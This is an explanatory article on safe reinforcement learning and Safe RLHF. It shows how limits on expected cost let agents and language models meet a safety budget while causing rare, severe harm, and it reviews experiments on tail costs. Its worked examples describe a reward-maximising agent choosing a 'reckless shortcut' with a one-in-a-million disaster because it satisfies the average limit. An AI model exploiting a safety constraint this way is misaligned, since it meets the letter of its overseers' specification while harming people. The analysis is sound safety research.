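# How average-cost safety limits permit rare disasters, and which risk orderings exclude them

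## Costs, policies and limits on expected cost

An expected-cost limit is a safety rule that caps the average harm a learning agent does. It is the usual safety requirement in safe reinforcement learning, the field that studies how agents can learn by trial and error without doing unacceptable damage, and researchers have since applied it to training language models. An agent that does a small harm in every run can have the same average as one that does no harm in most runs and causes a disaster in a few. Economists, statisticians and engineers have developed stricter ways of comparing risks, known as stochastic orders and risk measures, that depend on more of the distribution of outcomes than its average. Whether an AI safety specification should use one of them depends partly on what the expected-cost limit requires and why it became standard.

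### A robot and its costs

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent observes the current state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores progress on the task. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. As Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez explain in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a policy gives each possible action a probability, so it may choose at random. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward.

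One example is Point, a small simulated robot that can turn and drive forwards or backwards. Its task is to reach a series of goal positions on a floor dotted with circular danger zones. Point is part of Safety Gym, a set of test environments released by the AI company OpenAI in 2019. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei kept safety separate from the task. Moving towards a goal earns reward, while each step on which the robot does something unsafe, such as standing in a danger zone, adds a cost of 1. An episode is one complete run of the agent, and its cost, written C, is the sum of its step costs, so a higher C is always worse.

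A cost can measure how severe events are as well as how many occur. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind a stack of tyres. They defined the cost as the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions, so a hard crash had a higher cost than a scrape.

Safety Gym rearranges the floor at the start of every episode, so the same policy produces a different cost each time. What belongs to a policy is therefore a probability distribution of costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trained robot runs many episodes of 1,000 steps and that C takes only four values:

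| Cost t | Probability that C equals t | Probability that C exceeds t |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 400 | 0.01 | 0 |

The mean or expected cost, E[C], is the sum of the costs weighted by their probabilities, which here is 0.30 × 20 + 0.09 × 100 + 0.01 × 400 = 19. A quantile is a level that the cost has a given probability of not exceeding. The 0.9-quantile is 20, because 90 per cent of episodes cost 20 or less, and the 0.99-quantile is 100. The right-hand column gives points on the exceedance curve, which plots the probability that cost exceeds t for every t.

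When costs are never negative, the mean equals the area under the exceedance curve. The robot's curve has height 0.40 between 0 and 20, 0.10 between 20 and 100, and 0.01 between 100 and 400. The three areas are 8, 8 and 3, which again add up to 19. The portion of cost above 100, which distinguishes the worst episodes from the rest, contributes only 3 of those 19 units.

### The constrained Markov decision process

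Eitan Altman set out the theory of expected-cost limits in his 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Its publisher, Routledge, describes a single controller with several aims, such as short delays and high throughput, that optimises one while keeping the others within limits. The book's worked examples include controlling a queue.

A Markov decision process is the mathematical model of an agent in an environment, on the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost and a budget:

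maximise E[R] over all policies, subject to E[C] ≤ d

R is the total reward of an episode, C is its total cost, and d is the budget, which the designer chooses. Both expectations average over all the randomness in an episode, which comes from the starting state, the environment's responses and the policy's choices. Many papers also discount later rewards and costs by multiplying them by smaller and smaller factors, and some impose several costs with a budget for each. With a budget of 25, the expected cost of the robot in the table is 6 units below the limit.

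Ray and colleagues call this framework the "de-facto standard" for describing which policies count as safe. They also note that it can include other limits, such as limits on the probability of a high total cost or on the average of the worst outcomes. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven versions. When used without qualification, the name usually refers to the version that limits expected cost.

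### A price on expected cost

Many algorithms solve the problem by turning the limit into a price. They work with the Lagrangian, a single formula that combines the reward and the limit:

L(π, λ) = E[R] − λ(E[C] − d)

Here π is the policy and λ ≥ 0 is the multiplier. Training adjusts π to raise L and λ to lower it. λ rises when the mean cost is over budget, which increases the agent's penalty for each unit of cost, and falls when the mean cost is under budget, stopping if it reaches zero.

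OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer sets the fine in advance, the fares may be high enough to make reckless driving worthwhile. Under a constraint, the designer instead sets the acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

A second invented case shows what λ measures. A robot can take a cautious route, with expected reward 10 and expected cost 5, or a fast route, with expected reward 20 and expected cost 45. The budget is 25. The fast route adds 10 units of reward and 40 units of cost, so the two routes are equally attractive when λ is 0.25. The robot prefers the fast route when λ is lower and the cautious route when λ is higher. The best permitted policy chooses between them with a fair coin. Its expected reward is 15 and its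 expected cost is exactly 25, even though the fast route alone would break the limit. Raising the budget by one unit would let the robot take the fast route slightly more often and gain 0.25 in expected reward, which equals λ. Economists call the value of relaxing a limit by one unit a shadow price.

According to Ray and colleagues, a designer cannot work out before training which penalty will produce a desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent will be unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. A budget is easier to state because it refers to the outcome the designer cares about. Their argument supports limits over fixed penalties, but it does not by itself favour a limit on the mean over a limit on some other feature of the distribution.

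### The same limit in language-model training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which response they prefer. The language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The language model is the policy, and an episode is one prompt with one response.

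Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict in such comparisons, since a full answer to a dangerous question is both helpful and harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore had crowdworkers rank responses to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The crowdworkers also labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness rankings were used to train a reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels were used to train a cost model. The cost model learned to give the more harmful of two responses a higher cost, and to give harmful responses positive costs and harmless ones negative costs.

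The team's first statement of the goal was strict: maximise expected reward while keeping the cost at or below zero for every prompt and every response the model might produce. They then gave this up as "not straightforward using RL methods" and put a limit on the mean in its place:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

The average is over prompts x from the training set and the model's responses y. Dai and colleagues write the limit as E[C] + d ≤ 0, so their d is the negative of the budget here. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) and other later papers use the form above.

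This average differs from the robot's in several ways. Because costs can be negative, a very harmless response offsets a harmful one. The average also depends on the mix of prompts, which the developers choose. Starting in the second of three training rounds, Dai and colleagues added prompts from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke harmful output. The cost is also an estimate. On test data, the cost models from the three rounds correctly classified between 84.5 and 95.6 per cent of responses as safe or unsafe.

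The method worked well by the team's own measures. They started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, and human labellers judged 53.08 per cent of its responses to the evaluation prompts harmful. After three rounds, this fell to 2.45 per cent. The team also compared the moving multiplier with seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. Penalties of 0.5 or less, and of 5 or more, improved one goal at the expense of the other. Penalties of 1 and 2 did better, but still fell short of the moving multiplier in comparisons judged by the language model GPT-4. *BeaverTails* (2023), which applied the same kind of training to Alpaca-7B, plotted the full distribution of costs before and after training and found that it had shifted towards lower values. The fall in harm in these experiments is evidence for the method, though the limit used in training applied only to the mean cost.

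### Why the expected form became standard

Dai and colleagues moved from limiting the cost of every response to limiting the average cost because averages are easier to work with. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so an episode's expected cost splits into expected costs per step, just as its expected reward does. With λ fixed, the agent can treat reward minus λ times cost as a new reward, and the constrained problem becomes an ordinary one that standard algorithms already solve. Wachi and colleagues say that one reason the expected form is popular is that it shares this structure with the reward.

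A limit on the probability that a robot ever enters a danger zone during an episode is harder to handle. That probability is not a sum over steps, because a second visit adds nothing to it once the first has happened. Wachi and colleagues describe this kind of limit as hard to solve directly, and report that most work relies on approximations or extra assumptions. One approximation is to cap the expected number of unsafe steps. The probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed that number, so the same cap holds for the probability. This substitute is cautious because the expected number can be much larger than the probability. For example, a robot that enters a danger zone in 1 per cent of episodes, and stays there for 50 steps each time, has an expected count of 0.5.

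Altman also showed that the constrained problem reduces to a linear program, a type of optimisation problem with well-understood solution methods. The reduction uses the occupation measure, the share of time a policy spends in each combination of state and action. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) writes expected cost as the cost of each combination times its share, summed over all combinations. The robot with a mean cost of 19 spends 1.9 per cent of its 1,000 steps in danger zones, and whether it meets the limit depends only on that percentage. The unsafe steps can be spread evenly across episodes or bunched into a few without changing the expected cost, so a policy can meet the limit and still cause disasters.

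The linear program also justifies using the multiplier λ. If at least one policy keeps expected cost strictly below the limit, solving the problem through λ gives the same best value as solving it directly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof that this remains true in constrained reinforcement learning even though the objective is not convex in the policy's parameters, as is the case with neural networks. According to the survey, PPO-Lagrangian is the dominant method in practice. It combines proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, with a multiplier that changes during training.

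Early benchmark results encouraged the use of this method. Ray and colleagues trained several algorithms on the 18 Safety Gym environments that contain hazards and scaled the results so that unconstrained PPO scored 1. PPO-Lagrangian cut the excess of average cost over the budget to 0.026, but its reward was only 0.24. Constrained Policy Optimization, a more elaborate method, kept a reward of 0.784 but left an excess of 0.593. The researchers had expected Constrained Policy Optimization to do better. Their scoring also measured compliance by average cost, so an algorithm could score well without any check on its worst episodes.

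### The definition in 2026

Papers from 2026 still start from the same limit. *SGPC* (2026), which proposes a way to steady the training of simulated robots, compares algorithms by their cost curves under a cost limit of 25, which it calls the default. For language models, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) adopts the Safe RLHF limit on mean cost but makes the trade-off when the model generates its response instead of during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a confidence guarantee to the limit. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, that a limit on expected cost gives "no guarantees on worst-case or tail outcomes", and propose to constrain the whole distribution.

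Vignola and colleagues, who keep the definition, acknowledge the same point. They call their constraint the standard one for constrained Markov decision processes, and add that it is "not a guarantee that every realized trajectory has cost at most d", a trajectory being the record of one episode. Their algorithm does guarantee that, with high probability over the randomness of learning, every policy it selects during training has an expected cost within d. An agent that satisfies this guarantee can still exceed d on a given run, by any amount the environment allows, if its other runs have costs low enough to keep the average within d.

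## How a policy can meet an average limit and still cause disasters

A mean weights each cost by its probability, so a disaster of any size fits within the limit if it is rare enough. A disaster that is a thousand times as severe but a thousandth as likely adds the same amount to the mean. An expected-cost limit therefore lets an agent trade many small harms for one enormous harm, and an agent that maximises reward will do so whenever the trade increases its reward.

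### Four policies and a budget of 10

Suppose that a delivery robot's cost is the damage it does on one trip, in dollars, and that the budget is 10. Here are four policies it might follow:

| Policy | Cost of a trip | Mean cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 always | 10 | 10 |
| B | 1,000 with probability 0.01, otherwise 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| C | 10,000,000 with probability one in a million, otherwise 0 | 10 | 10,000,000 |
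| D | 11 with probability 0.001, otherwise 1 | 1.01 | 11 |

Policy A scuffs the floor on every trip, policy B breaks an expensive window on one trip in a hundred, and policy C burns down a building on one trip in a million. All three have a mean cost of exactly 10, so they all meet the limit and are equally safe by that measure. Policy D does a dollar's worth of damage on most trips and easily meets the limit, but unlike A, it occasionally costs more than 10.

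*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives a milder example with a budget of 25. The policy has zero cost in 90 of every 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within the limit, though one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget. The paper also explains that the usual training method does not correct this because the multiplier λ responds only to the gap between the mean cost and the budget. That gap is the same for policies A, B and C. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this weakness "expectation myopia".

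### What the limit guarantees

The limit does put a ceiling on how often disasters happen. Markov's inequality, a basic result in probability theory, applies to any cost that is never negative. For every level t above zero,

P(C ≥ t) ≤ E[C] / t ≤ d / t

The mean cost equals the area under the exceedance curve. If the cost reaches t with probability p, the curve has height at least p everywhere below t, so the area is at least t × p. So if the mean is at most d, p is at most d/t.

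An average-cost budget of 10 limits the probability of a cost of 1,000 or more to one in a hundred, and the probability of a cost of 10,000,000 or more to one in a million. Policies B and C have exactly these probabilities, so a limit on the average alone cannot guarantee lower ones.

The guarantee can be weak even when the environment caps the cost. With episodes of 1,000 steps and an average cost limit of 25, the Safety Gym robot could spend one whole episode in every 40 in danger, and stay out of danger in the other 39, without exceeding the limit.

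Whether one in a million is rare enough depends on how often the agent runs. A fleet of delivery robots that follows policy C and makes ten million trips a year will burn down ten buildings a year on average. A designer might want the probability to be no more than one in a billion. The budget that guarantees this is the size of the disaster times the permitted probability:

d = 10,000,000 × 0.000000001 = 0.01

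This budget, a thousandth of the original, excludes policy C, but it also excludes A and D, neither of which ever does more than 11 dollars' worth of damage. A robot whose worst damage is a scuffed floor could scuff it on only one trip in a thousand. To prevent disasters with a limit on the mean, the designer has to forbid almost all minor damage too. Even then, a policy that does 10 billion dollars' worth of damage with a probability of one in a trillion would pass.

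Harmless responses have negative costs in Safe RLHF, so Markov's inequality does not hold for its costs. Dai and colleagues introduced their budget to "exert control over the probability of generating harmful responses", but a limit on the average cost controls that probability only if costs also have a lower bound. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample. A model answers one prompt safely, at a cost of −10, and another unsafely, at a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though half its responses are unsafe.

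If no cost can fall below −m, adding m to every cost makes them all non-negative, and Markov's inequality then gives

P(C ≥ t) ≤ (d + m) / (t + m)

With an average limit of zero and a lowest possible cost of −10, as many as two thirds of responses could cost 5 or more. The bound gets weaker as the lowest possible cost falls, so the limit may permit more unsafe responses because very safe ones can offset them in the average.

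### Why an agent would choose such a policy

That the limit permits policy C does not mean that any agent will follow it. Training selects policies by their reward, however, and precautions often reduce reward. Suppose that an agent takes one of three actions in each episode:

| Action | Reward | Cost | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful shortcut | 1.9 | 10 always | 10 |
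| Reckless shortcut | 2 | 10,000,000 with probability one in a million, otherwise 0 | 10 |

With a budget of 10, the best permitted policy takes the reckless shortcut every time. The careful shortcut would remove the disaster and give up only 5 per cent of the reward, but it has the same mean cost, so the agent gains nothing under the limit by choosing it. Changing λ, the weight on cost, does not help either, because the agent subtracts 10λ from the reward of both shortcuts. The reckless one stays ahead by 0.1, and even a lead of a millionth would be enough for the agent to choose it.

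Halving the budget to 5 makes disasters rarer but no smaller. The agent can now take either shortcut in only half of its episodes. Mixing the safe route with the careful shortcut gives an expected reward of 1.45, and mixing it with the reckless shortcut gives 1.5, so the agent takes the reckless shortcut half the time, and the probability of disaster falls to one in two million. With a budget of 0.01, the agent would still take the reckless shortcut once in every thousand episodes, and only a budget of zero would stop it.

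The agent's choice depends on how much extra reward each shortcut brings per unit of mean cost, so this can happen even when the two mean costs differ. The careful shortcut brings 0.9 extra for 10 units, or 0.09 per unit. With a budget of 10, the reckless shortcut remains the better choice until its mean cost passes about 11.1, where its rate drops to 0.09. The agent can therefore prefer an action with both a higher mean cost and a far worse worst case. A larger budget makes the problem worse. If the budget were 20, the agent could take the reckless shortcut every time with 10 units to spare, λ would fall to zero, and the agent would drop any precaution that reduced its reward.

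An average limit sets no general ceiling on how bad a permitted disaster can be. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2023) proved that an optimal policy under an expected-cost limit can exceed the budget during a run by an arbitrarily large amount. The reckless shortcut also shows this, because dividing the probability of disaster by any number and multiplying its size by the same number does not change the best policy.

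In these examples the agent takes the risk before it knows how the episode will turn out, but *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that goes ahead even after a warning. The rover must drive through one of two tunnels, and its expected cost must not exceed 5. Tunnel A offers the higher reward but has a 50 per cent chance of containing rocks, which would damage the wheels at a cost of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The rover's sensor is correct 80 per cent of the time. If it reports rocks in tunnel A, the expected cost of entering rises to 8, but the rover still enters under the optimal policy. If it reports no rocks, the expected cost is only 2. Both reports are equally likely, so the expected cost before the report is exactly 5 and the policy meets the limit.

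Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction" and attribute it to how the problem is set up, not to the algorithms that solve it. If the rover made a new plan after a report of rocks, with the same budget of 5, it would choose tunnel B. They propose applying the limit again at every later point in the run, counting the cost so far. This keeps the rover out of tunnel A after a warning, but it would not exclude policy C, which gives no warning, because each added limit still applies only to expected cost.

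### How little an optimal policy needs to randomise

With a budget of 5, the agent in the shortcut example tosses a fair coin to choose between the safe route and the reckless shortcut. A single coin is enough in much larger problems too. *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint* (Beutler and Ross, 1985) studies systems with finitely many states, in which the controller maximises long-run average reward under one limit on long-run average cost. It assumes that the controller can always return the system to one particular state, that the policy with the highest reward breaks the limit, and that some non-random policy keeps the average cost below the limit. Beutler and Ross proved that, under these conditions, there is an optimal policy that is either non-random or a mixture of two non-random policies, chosen between at each step by tossing a biased coin. A note added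 in proof strengthens the result by showing that the optimal policy needs to randomise in at most one state, and there between only two actions.

Later work extended the result to several limits. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with K limits on average cost, a policy never needs to randomise in more than K states. For discounted costs, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M limits, an optimal policy needs at most M more actions than a non-random policy. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) uses Altman's book to derive a similar bound for processes with a fixed number of steps.

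A policy that randomises in only one state can still involve many coin tosses, because the agent may return to that state repeatedly. The 1996 article on the discounted case notes that such a policy may need infinitely many tosses. The theorems describe how much randomisation an optimal policy needs, but a trained neural network may well randomise in every state.

These results show that, outside that one state, an optimal policy takes a single fixed action in each state, the one with the best reward after subtracting its weighted expected cost. If that action carries a small chance of disaster, the agent takes that chance every time it reaches the state. Where the policy does randomise, one of the two policies in Beutler and Ross's proof has a mean cost above the limit and the other has a mean cost below it. The reckless shortcut, with its mean cost of 10, would exceed a limit of 5 on its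 own, but it is permissible because the agent takes the safe route the rest of the time. Banning randomisation would not solve the problem, though, because the rover's policy does not randomise.

### Steps, episodes, prompts, users and copies

Policies B and C offset a disaster in one episode with harmless behaviour in others. The same can happen under any limit on total or average cost.

An episode's total cost does not show how the cost was spread over the steps or in what order events happened. A total of 10 may come from a thousand steps that each cost 0.01 or from a single step that costs 10. To show why order matters, McMahan and Zhu give the example of a car whose cost is the fuel it burns and whose budget is the capacity of its tank. Refuelling counts as a negative cost, so a later refuelling can bring a planned route's total back within budget even if the tank would run dry halfway.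 They require the running total to stay within budget at every moment of every possible run, because a car "cannot run on expected or future gas".

Many theoretical guarantees for learning algorithms also let rounds of training offset one another. They bound the sum of the violations over all rounds, where a round's violation is the expected cost of its policy minus the budget, which is negative when the policy is safer than required. Suppose the budget is 10 and the policies alternate between expected costs of 0 and 20. The violations then alternate between −10 and 10 and add up to zero over each pair of rounds, although every second policy has twice the permitted expected cost. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) calls these offsets "error cancellations". Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, attribute them to the algorithms'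 tendency to swing back and forth around the best policy instead of settling on it. They count only the positive violations, so driving too cautiously in one round cannot make up for crashing into a wall in another. Within a round, low-cost runs can still offset high-cost ones, because the violation depends on the policy's average cost.

For language models, the average also runs over prompts, so very harmless responses to some prompts can offset harmful responses to others. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation", and they produced it in training experiments as well as in their two-prompt example. Their remedy replaces each cost C with max(C, 0), so that a very harmless response counts as zero instead of offsetting a harmful one. Because these adjusted costs are never negative, their average can be zero only if every response is safe. Peng and colleagues describe finding a model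 that satisfies this requirement as "notoriously challenging (if not impossible)". If a developer relaxes it to allow a small positive average, safe responses still can't offset harmful ones, but the problem of policy C returns because a sufficiently rare response can be arbitrarily harmful.

Some users may bear far more of the harm than others. Suppose that conversations with 1 per cent of a chatbot's users have a cost of 1,000 each and conversations with everyone else have a cost of zero. If all users talk to it equally often, a random conversation has the same distribution of costs as an episode of policy B, with the same mean of 10. But the harm falls on the same people every time, whereas under policy B it falls on a random trip. A separate limit for each user would reveal this, because the mean cost for the people affected is a hundred times the budget. It would not reveal a harm that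 is rare for every user. Chittepu and colleagues give leaks of private data as an example of a rare but severe harm in open-ended dialogue.

Developers can also run many copies of one model. If one copy in 10,000 controls a piece of critical equipment and causes 100,000 units of damage, while the others cause none, the average damage per copy is 10 units. Copies may fail together, which makes large total damage more likely without changing the average.

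Anyone setting a limit therefore needs to specify what it averages over. Applying the limit separately to each prompt, user or copy prevents good behaviour in one case from offsetting harm in another. But each separate limit still averages over the remaining randomness within its group, so a policy can meet any of these limits despite a one-in-a-million chance of very large harm.

### Disasters with other causes

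When policy C burns down a building, the designers have counted the damage correctly, the robot has met its limit, and conditions are the same as they were during testing. The limit allowed a distribution of costs that included this disaster. Other failures can cause similar accidents under an expected-cost limit, and they need different remedies.

The cost function may omit the harm. If a robot's cost counts only the steps it spends in danger zones, it can knock over a person elsewhere without adding to that cost. A cost function can also record that harm happened but not how severe it was. Chemingui and colleagues clip each episode's cost at the budget because they want to treat every episode over the limit as equally catastrophic. With a budget of 10, an episode that breaks a window and one that burns down a building would both be recorded as 10 if each exceeded the limit. A stricter limit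 on the distribution of C cannot recover information that C leaves out, so the remedy is a better measure of harm.

Training may also have failed to meet the limit. Tetteh and Fleming tested three algorithms in a simulated navigation task with a budget of 25. The resulting policies earned high rewards, but their mean costs were between 47 and 52. They note that the Lagrangian method does not guarantee that a neural network will satisfy even the limit on the mean. Checking the mean after training would catch these policies, but policies B and C would pass the same check if the mean were known exactly.

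Circumstances can also change after testing. If rain raises the probability of a broken window under policy B from 0.01 to 0.04, the mean cost rises from 10 to 40 and the robot no longer meets the limit. In Peng and colleagues' example, the model stays within its limit as long as the prompt it answers unsafely makes up no more than two thirds of its use. If that share rises to 80 per cent, the average cost becomes 2 and the model breaks the limit, even though it hasn't changed. Testing under a wider range of conditions, or monitoring the mean after deployment, can reveal such shifts. Neither would give a reason to reject policy C, because its mean cost is 10 both before and after the fire.

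## What experiments have measured

Most tests of safe reinforcement learning report only a policy's average cost. In October 2026, Tetteh and Fleming published a test on simulated robots in which they recorded the cost of every episode and examined the worst episodes. The main experiment on language models dates from 2024, and most later experiments count unsafe responses without measuring how harmful they are.

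### The worst ten episodes in a hundred

Tetteh and Fleming used Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and a cost budget of 25. After training, they ran each policy for 100 episodes, each on a new floor layout, and calculated its mean cost and the average cost of its ten worst episodes, which is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level 0.1. They called a policy tail-safe if its CVaR was also within 25.

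The first experiments tested five standard algorithms that limit expected cost. PPO-Lagrangian, SAC-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian use the multiplier λ, while Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and FOCOPS build the limit into each policy update. There were three tasks. In PointGoal1, the Point robot drives to a series of goals. PointGoal2 is a more cluttered version, and in PointButton1 the robot presses buttons. All five algorithms ran on PointGoal1 and some also ran on the other two tasks, which gave nine combinations of algorithm and task, with one to four training runs each.

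No combination was tail-safe. The average cost of the worst tenth was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. But eight of the nine combinations also broke the limit on the mean. The table gives the PointGoal1 results and two results from later tests on PointPush1, in which the robot pushes a box to a goal.

| Task | Method | Reward | Mean cost | Average cost of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
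| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointPush1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 8 | 76 |
| PointPush1 | OQ-SAC | −0.1 | 20 | 204 |

The three methods with the highest rewards had about twice the permitted mean cost, so their bad tails are weak evidence against expected-cost limits. CPO on PointGoal1 and both methods on PointPush1 provide stronger evidence, because their mean costs were within the budget of 25 but their worst episodes averaged three to eight times that amount. For CPO, the worst tenth of episodes contributed 13.9 of the 19 units of mean cost, and the rest averaged less than 6 per episode. On PointPush1, the worst tenth accounted for nearly all the cost.

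SAC-Lagrangian on PointPush1 is the clearest of these cases. The published averages and the spread between runs imply that all three of its training runs met the limit on the mean and failed in the tail. CPO's result is less conclusive because its figures are averages over three training runs, one of which may have broken the limit on the mean. OQ-SAC, Tetteh and Fleming's own method, already penalises tail cost, so its result cannot be attributed to an expected-cost limit.

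All three policies had also learned little of their task. CPO earned about a ninth of the best reward on PointGoal1, and the two methods on PointPush1 earned none. An agent that takes the reckless shortcut accepts a rare disaster because it brings more reward, but these robots gained almost nothing from their bad episodes. The results therefore show that a policy with an acceptable mean cost can have a bad tail, but they don't show that pursuing reward caused it.

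The costs are also capped, because they count unsafe steps and an episode has at most 1,000. The experiments therefore show unsafe steps bunching into a few episodes, which is a mild version of policy B. Nothing in these environments could produce policy C's fire, and a sample of 100 episodes would almost certainly not include an event that rare. More than a third of such samples would not include even policy B's broken window.

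### Stricter constraints on the same tasks

Tetteh and Fleming next asked whether a stricter constraint could bring the tail within budget without sacrificing the reward. They made 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1, using four kinds of constraint. In 13 runs, the agent learned to predict whether a violation lay ahead, and the prediction determined how heavily cost counted or whether the agent pursued reward. In four, the agent could observe how much of its budget remained, and it received a penalty instead of reward once it exceeded that budget. In 12, λ responded to the highest cost in the last ten training episodes, or to their mean cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation. In the remaining nine, the agent estimated a distribution of future cost for each action and received a penalty based on the worst part of that distribution.

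All four approaches failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, the reward fell towards zero, but the average cost of the worst tenth stayed above about 130 on PointGoal1 and between 200 and 420 on PointButton1. Seventeen of the PointGoal1 policies, including one with no constraint, went through the full test of 100 episodes, and none was tail-safe. Each configuration had only one training run.

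Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the danger zones may lie where the robot has to go, so penalizing danger also penalizes doing the task. That could explain the loss of reward, but not why the tail stayed so high after the reward had gone. A robot that stayed on clear floor would have no cost, so safe policies exist, and the algorithms may have failed to find them.

Excessive caution during training is another possible cause. An agent that avoids every risky-looking area may never learn a good route through it. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a small grid world in which an earlier risk-averse method settled on poor policies for this reason. The paper's own method, which steers the agent towards uncertain areas during training, found the correct solution. OQ-SAC adapts this newer method, combining its exploration with a penalty on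 tail cost. It still failed on all four navigation tasks in the later round, which suggests that better exploration alone is not enough there.

### Speed limits were easier to keep

The same later round included four locomotion tasks, in which simulated bodies (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Ant and Walker2d) learn to move forwards. Each step above a speed limit adds 1 to the episode's cost, and the budget is again 25. OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on the first three tasks and in four of five runs on Walker2d. In the fifth Walker2d run, its worst episodes had an average cost of 28.3.

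Tetteh and Fleming also tested a version of OQ-SAC that penalised only mean cost on HalfCheetah and Hopper. It was tail-safe in every run, so tail safety did not require a penalty on tail cost. On Hopper it earned an average reward of 1,246, compared with 877 for the full method. SAC-Lagrangian, which limits only mean cost, was tail-safe on Ant and Walker2d. It was not tail-safe on HalfCheetah or Hopper, where its mean costs of 308 and 70 also exceeded the limit. With its training budget lowered to 10 on HalfCheetah and 5 on Hopper, it produced tail-safe policies on both, though Tetteh and Fleming tried each budget in only one training run.

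Lowering the budget also has a mathematical justification. When costs are never negative, the average of the worst tenth cannot exceed ten times the mean, so a mean of 2.5 or less guarantees a tail average within 25. The locomotion policies stayed within 25 with looser training budgets. In these tasks, an expected-cost limit was usually enough to control the tail, provided that the algorithm met it.

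Tetteh and Fleming attribute the contrast to how often an episode is both safe and rewarding. In 200 test episodes, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in every episode on HalfCheetah and in 99.5 per cent on Walker2d, and earned high rewards on both. On PointGoal2, its safe episodes earned almost nothing. On PointButton1, only 7 per cent of episodes were safe and earned a high reward.

Part of this explanation follows from the definition of tail safety. If the ten worst episodes in a hundred have an average cost of 25 or less, the mildest of those ten must also have a cost of 25 or less, so at least 91 episodes are within budget. A tail-safe policy therefore always has frequent safe episodes. Safe episodes on the navigation tasks were rarely rewarding, which is more informative because it suggests a conflict between safety and the task that is absent from locomotion.

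To examine that conflict, Tetteh and Fleming changed the number of danger zones on PointGoal1 and trained OQ-SAC once for each setting:

| Danger zones | Reward | Episodes within budget | Average cost of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

The tail got worse as the floor became more dangerous, except in the run with two zones. In that run, 94 episodes were within budget, but the other six must have cost at least 177 on average. The run with one zone may be the study's best example of a useful policy that is safe on average and unsafe in the tail. The policy earned a high reward and stayed within budget in 90 episodes, while the other ten cost 40.9 on average. The paper does not give the run's mean cost, but these figures imply that it was below 27 and probably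 well within the limit.

One run per setting is too few to establish a trend, and no setting was tail-safe. Most of the study's other results rest on three training runs, with each tail estimate based on ten episodes per run. The researchers note that at least one method controlled the tail on every locomotion task, but none did on any navigation task. Any other difference between the two groups of tasks could therefore explain the outcome.

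### Very safe answers that offset unsafe ones

In 2024, Peng and colleagues tested whether safety compensation, in which very safe responses offset harmful ones, happens in training. They chose three sets of prompts. Before training, the average cost of Alpaca-7B's responses was above zero on the first set, close to zero on the second and below zero on the third. The model therefore already met an average-cost limit of zero on the third set, although nearly half its responses there were unsafe.

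They then trained the model with the Safe RLHF limit and with their own method, rectified policy optimization, which counts negative costs as zero. They ran each experiment five times. On the third set, training under the average limit did not improve safety further, as expected when the model already satisfies the limit. By the end, about a third of the 128 responses in each training batch were still unsafe under the average limit, compared with only a few under the rectified method.

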